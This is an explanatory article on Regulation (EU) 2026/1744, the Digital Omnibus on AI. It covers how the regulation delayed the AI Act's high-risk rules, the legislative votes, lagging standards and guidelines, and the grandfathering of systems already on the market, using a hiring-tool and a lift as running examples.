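# The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI: how Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed the AI Act

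## The AI Act and how it came to be amended

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), is the first amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is best known for delaying the AI Act's strictest rules, those for "high-risk" AI systems. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for some systems, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for others. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It gives new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and lightens several duties for companies.

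The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, took a little over three years to pass. The Commission, the executive body that proposes EU laws, put forward a draft on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council's *Timeline* of its work on AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

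### How the Act sorts AI

The Act's requirements for an AI system depend mostly on what people use it for and how much harm that use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk, and a hiring tool can illustrate most of the scheme. Suppose a software company sells a program that reads applicants' CVs, compares them with the job description and with past hires, and gives the recruiter a ranked list of the five best candidates. A supermarket chain buys it to fill jobs in its shops.

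The prohibited practices are at the top of the scale. There are nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. If the supermarket used its software to infer employees' moods from their faces, it would fall under the ban on emotion recognition. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added the ninth, on intimate imagery and child abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

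High-risk systems come next and are lawful only if they meet strict requirements. The Commission's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery and CV-sorting software for recruitment, so the supermarket's tool is high-risk.

For some lower-risk systems, the Act requires only transparency. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), lists the four cases that Article 50 covers: AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates synthetic content, systems for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or texts on matters of public interest. A chatbot that questioned the supermarket's applicants would fall under the first, and the applicants would have to know that they were dealing with a machine. Most AI, such as an app that assigns desks at the supermarket's head office, faces little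 or no regulation under the Act.

General-purpose AI models fall outside this scale and have their own rules. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many other systems. The large language models behind OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini are the usual examples. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on these models; Parliament and the Council added it, according to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The duties depend on what a model can do. Companies that develop the most advanced models must notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If the hiring tool runs on another firm's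 language model, that firm is responsible for the model and the software company for the hiring tool.

### The two routes to high-risk status

A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways, both in the European Commission's *Article 6*, part of its online edition of the Act.

One route goes through product safety law, and a system must meet two conditions to qualify. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that product must need a check by an outside body before sale. A safety component is, roughly, a part that protects people or property from harm, or whose failure endangers them. Systems that qualify this way are Annex I systems. The AI Act applies directly to products in Section A of the annex, while its requirements for products in Section B come in through the sector's own law. Where to draw the line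 between the two sections was one of the points on which Parliament and the Council had to compromise in 2026.

The other route depends only on the system's intended use. Annex III lists uses in sensitive areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and biometrics, and a system intended for one of these uses is an Annex III system even if it is software with no physical product. Recruitment is in point 4.

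Annex III has a filter, however. A system on the list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, because it only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished,
- detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing the human assessment, or
- prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

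None of these exceptions is open to a system that profiles people.

The European Commission's *Employment* examples show how the filter applies. A tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The supermarket's tool is therefore high-risk. A program that only schedules interviews and sends reminders is exempt. So is one that files incoming CVs in a searchable database, which the Commission describes as a narrow procedural task, although it cites the exception for preparatory tasks. A background-check tool that labels applicants "high risk" cannot use the filter because it profiles them. A tool that jobseekers use to improve their own CVs falls outside Annex III because the employer isn't involved.

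The provider makes this judgement about its own product and has an obvious interest in the outcome. As a safeguard, the Act requires a provider that considers its Annex III system harmless to document why before putting it on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority if asked.

### Who must do what, and who checks

The Act divides responsibilities between two main roles, defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. If the supermarket had commissioned the tool and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

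Most of the obligations fall on the provider. For hiring software, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* lists risk assessment, technical documentation, bias testing and human oversight. The provider must also keep the system's automatic logs, draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and correct faults, according to the extract from the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The deployer has fewer obligations. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The supermarket would have to give its staff that notice if it used the ranking tool on them to fill a post internally.

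Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment to show whether it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessment for each type of system. For biometric systems, the provider may do it alone only if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to carry out outside assessments. Products in Section A of Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law. For the remaining Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, the provider does the assessment without a notified body, though the Commission may later extend outside assessment to these systems.

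That makes the technical standards important. A harmonised standard is a European standard that is drawn up at the Commission's request and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities must presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements, which is known as a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities. With a standard, a software company that examines its own product can work through a known list instead of guessing what an authority will later accept.

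The market surveillance authority is a national body that checks AI systems once they are on sale and can order their correction or withdrawal. For a hiring tool whose provider assessed it internally, this authority is the first outside body with the power to inspect it.

### The original timetable

Lawmakers phased in the Act's provisions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original dates:

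| Date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, notified bodies, governance, and penalties (except fines on providers of general-purpose models) |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including transparency duties and the rules for Annex III systems |
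| 2 August 2027 | Rules for Annex I systems |

The first three dates did not change. The fourth, 2 August 2026, was a problem because the software company would have needed to finish the conformity assessment for its hiring tool by then.

### From proposal to law

By late 2025 the means to do such an assessment properly were missing. According to recital 2 of the Omnibus, the late standards and member states' delays in setting up their supervisory and assessment frameworks made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of its seventh "omnibus", a package that changes several laws at once to simplify them. Two companion proposals, one on data law and one on digital wallets for businesses, were still before Parliament in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release on the final vote.

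Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Five days later, Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties, which handled the proposal jointly, adopted theirs by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

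Negotiators reached a provisional deal in the early hours of 7 May. It set fixed dates for the high-risk rules and added the ban on AI-made intimate imagery, which had become a political priority after the scandal over sexualised pictures from the chatbot Grok. The Commission had proposed to amend two regulations, the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation law. The negotiations added a third, the law on machinery, which also appears in the final title.

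The Council promised in a letter of 13 May to approve Parliament's text if it matched the provisional deal, according to the European Parliament's legislative resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The two committees endorsed the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The presidents of the two institutions signed the law in Strasbourg on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

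The Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. Some secondary accounts give other dates. Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, for example, dates the adoption to 29 May, when neither institution voted on the text.

Parliament and the Council hurried at the end because a proposal to delay a duty does not suspend it. Until the Omnibus was in force, the AI Act's own timetable applied, and the duties for Annex III systems would have become binding on 2 August 2026 despite the agreement the two institutions reached in May. The software company would then have been selling its tool under rules that everyone expected to be postponed, without the standards meant to help it comply. Parliament and the Council therefore declared in May that they intended to finish before 2 August, according to Parliament's announcement, reposted by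 PubAffairs Bruxelles as *AI Act*.

The Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force on the third day after publication, six days before the AI Act's old high-risk rules would have begun to apply. In recital 46, the European Union justifies this timing by citing urgency "with a view to the imminent general application" of the Act. The AI Act itself had entered into force on the twentieth day after its publication. With the same wait, the Omnibus would have entered into force on 13 August, after the old high-risk rules had applied for eleven days.

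### The vote of 16 June

Parliament gave its final approval by a comfortable margin, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Support was much weaker than in March, when 569 members voted in favour, 45 voted against and 23 abstained. Abstentions therefore rose sharply, while opposition barely grew. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, on the vote-tracking site HowTheyVote.eu, gives the breakdown by political group.

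| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
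| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The law passed with the votes of the centre and the Greens. The three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, and more than half of the votes against came from The Left.

The two members who steered the bill through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, told the chamber that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, spoke of extending certain timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". McNamara's description is more accurate, because the pause covers the high-risk rules, while most other duties kept their dates.

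France stood out in the roll call. Of the 73 French members who voted, 7 were in favour, 9 were against and 57 abstained, accounting for a third of all abstentions in the chamber. Germany's members voted 66 to 11 in favour with 13 abstentions, and Sweden's voted 19 to 2 in favour with none. Isabelle Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that the French delegations in Renew Europe and among the Socialists largely abstained, although their groups backed the law by wide margins. Szczepanski adds that the French Socialists voted against the negotiated text at the decisive vote. If that means the vote of 16 June, it can be true of only a few of them, because only four members of the whole Socialist group voted no.

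## How the high-risk deadlines were moved

The Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk AI by amending Article 113 of the AI Act, which sets when each part of the Act starts to apply. Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, now applies to Annex III systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, which is 16 months later than under the original Act. For Annex I systems, such as AI safety components in lifts, it applies from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

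Those three sections contain most of what people call the high-risk rules. Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk. Section 2 sets requirements for those systems, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Section 3 sets out what providers and deployers must do, such as running a quality management system or telling workers that their employer is using a high-risk system on them.

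One paragraph in Section 1, Article 6(5), was not delayed. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. If it had been postponed too, the Commission would have had no duty to publish them until the day companies had to comply.

The interval between the two high-risk deadlines shrank from twelve months to eight, because Annex III systems got the longer delay. Recital 40 nevertheless describes the new interval as consistent with the original one.

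### The conditional start that the Commission wanted

Under the European Commission's original proposal of 19 November 2025, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would have started a set time after the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. If that decision came late or never came, the rules would have started on a backstop date.

| Version | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
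|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after the decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Omnibus | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the proposal, the support measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical specifications that the Commission adopts itself) and Commission guidelines. The Commission could arguably have started the countdown to the deadlines before the standards were complete, based on guidelines alone, if it judged them adequate.

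This mechanism could only have made the rules start earlier than the dates in the final law. If the Commission had taken its decision on 1 February 2027, the rules for hiring software would have started on 1 August 2027, four months before the backstop. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected hiring software, because the backstop would have come first. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, a report on the proposal, noted that the Commission had kept the right to speed up the start as well as to delay it.

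Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's latest dates and removed the possibility of an earlier start. The Omnibus does not directly explain why. The closest explanation is a sentence in recital 40 that mentions legal certainty and avoiding further delays, but that sentence is about the Commission's responsibility to have the support measures ready in time.

The case for fixed dates can be inferred from the proposal. Under it, a software company could have had as little as six months' notice of the deadline for completing its conformity assessment. The company would also have had to guess what support measures the Commission would consider "adequate", which the proposal did not define. And the Commission would have been judging its own work, since it had to write some of those measures.

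That certainty removes the chance of an earlier start. If everything had been ready by the end of 2026, the rules could have protected job applicants by the middle of 2027.

### The reason for the delay

The stated reason for the delay is that the standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule. According to recital 40, keeping the August 2026 date could have significantly increased compliance costs.

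In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August 2025. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, companies still had no harmonised standard to follow.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and had published it by the end of the month. It became a harmonised standard only on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was more than three years after the request and more than a year after the second deadline.

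EN 18286 also covers only a small part of what companies need. It deals with how AI providers in any sector should set up and maintain their quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). This corresponds to Article 17 of the AI Act, one of the provider's duties in Section 3. The hiring-software company can use the standard to organise its internal procedures, but because the other standards are unfinished, it has no harmonised standard for showing that its rankings are accurate, that its training data are good enough or that a recruiter can oversee the tool properly.

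The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, has also asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). Because of the presumption of conformity, whoever writes a harmonised standard has a large say in what the law requires in practice.

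Member states were also late in designating their national authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, only a limited number had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It lists Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, as well as Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, where designations were not yet final.

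The facts behind the delay are correct, but it is less clear whether they justify 16 months. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the hiring-software company could have assessed its own product in August 2026 without one, though at greater expense and risk. The lack of standards was more serious for providers of biometric systems, who would have needed a notified body.

The same recital contains a better argument for the delay, the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states. For example, without standards or final guidelines, each national authority would have had to work out for itself what counts as sufficient human oversight. In a country with no authority, nobody would have checked. A company's obligations would have depended heavily on where it sold its product.

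The Commission never compared its proposed delay with a shorter one. It described its amendments as technical and stated in the proposal that there were no policy options it could usefully test in an impact assessment. Parliament and the Council chose a different option within months, so alternatives evidently existed. The Commission estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for the whole proposal, but this includes savings from simpler paperwork and other changes, so it doesn't show how much the delay alone would save.

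Nor were the standards bodies and member states the only ones running late. The Commission was behind with its own guidelines.

### Where the guidelines stand

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines were still a draft when the Omnibus entered into force four days later. Guidance on reporting serious incidents, due in August 2025, was also late. The Commission published a draft that September and still had not issued a final version in the summer of 2026.

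The Omnibus adds deadlines for two other documents:

- By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines for makers of products in Section A of Annex I. They should explain how to fit checks for AI risks into the risk and quality management that sector law already requires.
- By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, in which a provider sets out how it will track a system's performance after sale. The guidance must include a template, which recital 41 describes as voluntary. The original Act had empowered the Commission to impose a common one.

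The Omnibus left Article 6(5) unchanged, so the deadline for the classification guidelines is still February 2026, which the Commission missed. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists these guidelines among the documents due in August 2027, but the Omnibus contains no such deadline.

The Commission's proposal gave providers of Annex III systems six months to prepare once the support measures were available. By that standard, the hiring-software company should have everything it needs by 2 June 2027, but the monitoring guidance is due three months later, only three months before the rules start. The proposal gave makers of Annex I products twelve months, and they should get that long if the Commission is on time, because their guidelines are due a year and a day before their rules start.

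Much of the other guidance has no date. In its proposal, the Commission promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements, the duties of providers and deployers, responsibilities along the supply chain, and the changes to a system that count as a "substantial modification". Under Recital 40, the Commission should have its support measures in place "in due time". A recital helps to interpret a law but doesn't create a duty, so a company could hardly use this one to excuse complying late.

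### Duties outside the three sections

The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and nothing else. Several provisions elsewhere in the Act also concern high-risk systems, and on the face of it they have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Five of them matter here:

- Article 43, on conformity assessment
- Article 49, on registration in the EU database
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale
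- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents to the authorities
- Article 86, on the right of people affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the AI system's role

All five presuppose a high-risk system. But Article 6, the rule in Section 1 that makes a system high-risk, does not apply yet. This raises the question of whether the hiring-software company had to start reporting serious incidents in August 2026.

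The old Article 113 avoided this problem for Annex I systems. Its point (c), reproduced in *EU AI Act*, an online copy of the law, postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever they appeared in the Act. The Commission's proposal kept that point and added a new one for the conditional start. Parliament and the Council replaced the old point, which removed the phrase about corresponding obligations.

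Under the old text, a lift maker's duty to report serious incidents would have started on 2 August 2027. Read literally, the new text would have started it a year earlier, on 2 August 2026, because nothing in it postpones Article 73. Since the law was meant to give companies more time, the loss of the phrase looks more like a drafting accident than a decision.

Other parts of the Act also suggest that the five articles have no practical effect yet. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Until those requirements apply, a provider has no legal requirements against which to demonstrate compliance. The monitoring plan under Article 72 is part of the technical documentation, which is also a Section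 2 requirement.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) leads to the same conclusion. For systems put on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly from those dates onwards. So even if a court decided that a hiring tool on sale in early 2027 was already high-risk, the rules would not apply to it without such a change.

Article 86 is the hardest of the five to dismiss. It gives a right to people affected by decisions based on a high-risk system "listed in Annex III", and the delay does not mention Annex III. A rejected job applicant could argue that the list is enough to identify the tool as high-risk. The annex's own reference to Article 6(2), the rule that gives the list its legal effect, weakens this argument. The applicant's reading would also cover harmless systems that the Act is meant to exempt, because without Article 6 there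 is no filter to exclude them.

The most plausible reading is that the five articles formally apply but impose no duties on anyone until Article 6 also applies. The Omnibus does not address the question, so this reading is inferred from the law's wording and purpose. It fits *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, which refers to a postponement of the provisions "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". A court could still disagree, and a claimant would have the best chance under Article 86.

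### A hiring tool and a lift

Suppose the software company launches its CV-ranking tool in February 2027 and sells it to the supermarket chain. On the reading above, the company needs no conformity assessment, CE mark or registration under the AI Act for that sale. The supermarket can use the tool to fill a post internally without giving its staff the notice that Article 26 will require, because that article is in Section 3. An applicant ranked last by the tool cannot count on Article 86 for an explanation.

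If the company launches a new tool in January 2028, it must complete its own assessment, register the tool and draw up the declaration of conformity before the first sale. The supermarket must tell its workers before using the tool on them.

A company that thinks a program such as an interview scheduler is harmless must still document why it qualifies for the filter. This duty is in Article 6(4), so it also starts on 2 December 2027.

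An example of the other case is a manufacturer that builds two AI components into a new lift model. One uses a camera to monitor the doorway and stops the doors from closing on a passenger. The other predicts where people will call the lift and sends empty cars there.

The lift's door system is a safety component because it is meant to prevent injuries. If the lift needs an outside check before sale, the door system is an Annex I system and must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028, a year later than under the original Act. Lifts remain under these rules, as Reed Smith notes, whereas machinery now has a separate route. The system that dispatches empty cars is only meant to shorten waiting times. The new Article 6(1a) excludes components that serve solely to improve performance or convenience, unless a failure would endanger someone. The 2028 date therefore does not apply to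 the dispatch system if a malfunction could only make people wait longer.

Notified bodies that already check lifts may also assess the AI in them, on certain conditions, but the amended Article 43 requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the rules for lifts begin. The manufacturer would be wise to ask its usual notified body well before January 2028 whether it intends to apply.

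### If the standards are late again

If the standards are late again, the high-risk rules will start on the new dates anyway, as they would have under the Commission's backstop.

The schedule for Annex III systems is already tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal three months after the standards bodies adopted it. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the rules start. Companies would then have almost no time to apply them.

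Some companies would suffer more than others. The hiring-software company could still assess its own tool, but it would have to work out for itself what the requirements mean. A provider of biometric systems would have to pay a notified body, and some makers of Section A products could have to do the same. Where sector law lets a manufacturer skip the outside check by applying harmonised standards, the amended Article 43 allows this only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements in Section 2. A single missing standard could therefore force the manufacturer to pay for the outside check.

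These manufacturers may also have to wait longer for standards that suit them. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request joint standards, which would let a company comply with the AI Act and its sector's law together. Recital 21 calls for basing them on existing harmonised standards under each law, but most of the AI requirements don't have any yet.

The Commission could fill some of the gaps by adopting common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. Guidelines would be quicker to produce, but following them does not give companies that presumption.

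The remaining possibility is another postponement by law. The Omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with Parliament and the Council in a hurry. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by late March 2027 to keep the Annex III rules from starting that December, months before the guidance due in August and September.

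## Systems already on the market

Under the grandfathering clause in the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it reached the market or went into service before the rules start to apply to it, unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. The new start dates therefore set the cut-off at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

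The original Act had the same exemption, but with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The later cut-off also exempts Annex III systems launched in the sixteen months after that date. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* described this effect before the change was adopted. The 2026 cut-off also applied to Annex I systems, so their makers gained two more years to qualify for the exemption, although the rules for those systems were delayed by only one year.

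The article refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", which is imprecise because parts of that chapter, such as the rules on notified bodies, have applied since August 2025. Recital 39 refers to systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, which points to the two high-risk dates.

The exemption covers buyers as well as sellers because it applies to "operators", which include providers, deployers, importers and distributors, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. A supermarket that uses an exempt hiring tool in 2029 therefore doesn't have to tell its staff about it, and a rejected applicant cannot demand an explanation under Article 86.

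Read literally, Article 111(2) frees exempt systems from the whole Act except its prohibitions. A recruitment chatbot launched in 2027 would then not have to disclose that it is a machine, while a harmless chatbot in an online shop would. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this. Recital 39 requires a provider that significantly changes a system's design to meet the provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems", which suggests that the exemption covers only those provisions.

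### One unit is enough

EU product law normally treats each unit separately, so a manufacturer that sells a hundred identical lifts places a product on the market a hundred times. Under Recital 39, however, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. This exemption has no general end date.

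This rule is only in the recital. The article refers to systems "that have been placed on the market", which could also mean individual units. A court would probably follow the recital, since the article's wording allows that reading, but a rival or a rejected applicant could argue otherwise.

The Commission's proposal contained the rule in almost the same words, according to the copy published by the Council of the European Union. Parliament's two lead negotiators considered the exemption in March 2026 and chose to "keep grandfathering clause" (European Parliament, *Co-Rapporteurs Package proposal*, 2026). The position the European Parliament (2026) adopted later that month shortened the same article's grace period for marking AI content but did not change the exemption for high-risk systems.

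Suppose the software company first sells its CV-ranking tool to the supermarket chain on 15 November 2027. In March 2029 it sells the same tool, unchanged, to a hotel chain. Both sales are exempt, even though the hotel chain bought the tool fifteen months after the rules began to apply.

Suppose instead that the first sale takes place on 15 January 2028. The high-risk rules apply to the company and to both customers. In 2029 an applicant could face two almost identical tools from competing companies, one with bias testing and human oversight required by the AI Act and one without, because one company launched two months earlier.

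A company that is running late might try to supply one copy in time. It wouldn't need a paying customer, because the Act's definition of making a system available includes free supply as part of a commercial activity. It is less clear whether a trial version would count. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) discusses "private previews", in which developers give selected corporate customers early access to an updated system. Schnurr considers it uncertain whether they belong to development or to deployment. A company that relied on a preview from November 2027 would have to show that it had already supplied the product commercially, and that the version it sold later had the same design.

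### Public authorities and the EU's own databases

High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Their providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by then, even if the design hasn't changed. The Omnibus delayed the start of the Annex III rules but kept this deadline, so the gap between the two shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

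If the software company also advertises its 2027 tool to city councils, the company and the councils that use the tool must make it comply with the Act by August 2030. A provider whose sales material and instructions mention only private employers has a better argument that the date doesn't apply, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it. Selling directly to a council would weaken that argument. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance guide from the law firm A&O Shearman, recommends accounting for the 2030 date in procurement and contracts.

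Article 111(1) sets a separate compliance deadline for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems for borders, migration and justice. Annex X lists these systems, which include the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System and the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac. Components that reached the market or went into service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030.

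Because the Omnibus didn't amend Article 111(1), a newer high-risk component could have to comply about five months before an older one. A component that goes into service in July 2027 has until the end of 2030. One that goes into service in October 2027 is too late for Article 111(1) but still early enough for Article 111(2), which requires systems for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030.

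### When software changes

It is easy to tell whether two lifts are of the same type and model, because the manufacturer names each model and builds every unit to the same design. "Model" here means a product model, not an AI model. The Act defines neither "type" nor "model", and neither word fits the hiring tool well. If the tool runs on the company's own servers, there are no separate units, and all customers may receive each update at the same time.

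Version numbers are a poor guide because the company chooses them. Recital 39 makes the exemption depend on an unchanged design, so a more useful test is whether the tool the hotel chain gets in 2029 differs significantly in design from the one the supermarket got in 2027. That can be hard to judge if, for example, the company trains a separate ranking model on each employer's past hires, because the two customers then have the same software around different AI models.

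The Omnibus doesn't define a "significant change" either, but recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system's launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

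An exempt tool has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging a change. Schnurr points out this problem for general-purpose AI systems, and it also applies to older high-risk systems. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment, but an exempt tool has no such assessment. On a strict reading, any update that affects accuracy or bias could end the exemption, whereas on a generous one, an update could hardly affect compliance with requirements that never applied to the tool. The sensible test is probably whether the tool's risks have grown or its purpose has changed since the version on sale just before the cut-off.

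Suppose the company first sells its tool in June 2027 and retrains the ranking model in May 2028. If it uses the latest twelve months of applications, keeps the same kind of data and gets much the same results, the tool should stay exempt. Schnurr considers a similar case and notes that such retraining may slightly shift performance across demographic groups. A larger shift would weaken the company's claim to the exemption. If the company also replaces the underlying language model with a newer one and the rankings change markedly, relying on the exemption would be risky.

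In a clearer example from Schnurr, a retailer starts using its hiring tool to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate it. The retailer would then become the provider and take on the provider's duties, because it made the changes.

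If the retraining in May 2028 counts as significant, the company gets no new grace period and must comply fully, including with a conformity assessment. Schnurr explains that the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules, allows manufacturers of modified products to reuse tests on the parts that a change didn't affect. That would be little help here, because the company has no earlier tests under the AI Act.

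There was still no official guidance on this point in the summer of 2026. The Commission's draft classification guidelines cover only classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and in June, according to Schnurr, the AI Office was still working on guidelines for substantial modifications. Schnurr suggests that it borrow from the EU's guidance on medical devices, which has a flowchart and examples of software changes that do and don't count as significant. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, takes a similar approach, with a test of whether an update creates risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.

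Schnurr wants the definition to exclude routine updates so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which would benefit from a lenient rule, are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, although CERRE states that the views are Schnurr's own. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, a safeguard that could cost such companies money. Exempt tools need this check most. After three years of monthly updates, the hiring tool could have little in common with the 2027 version, even if no single update was significant.

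### The case against the exemption

Before the Omnibus passed, critics argued that the delay and the exemption together reward companies for launching early. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, calling the provision "a loophole". Lagodinsky warned that the incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems, because they have the most obligations to avoid. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 could remain outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory expected some companies to rush risky products onto the market.

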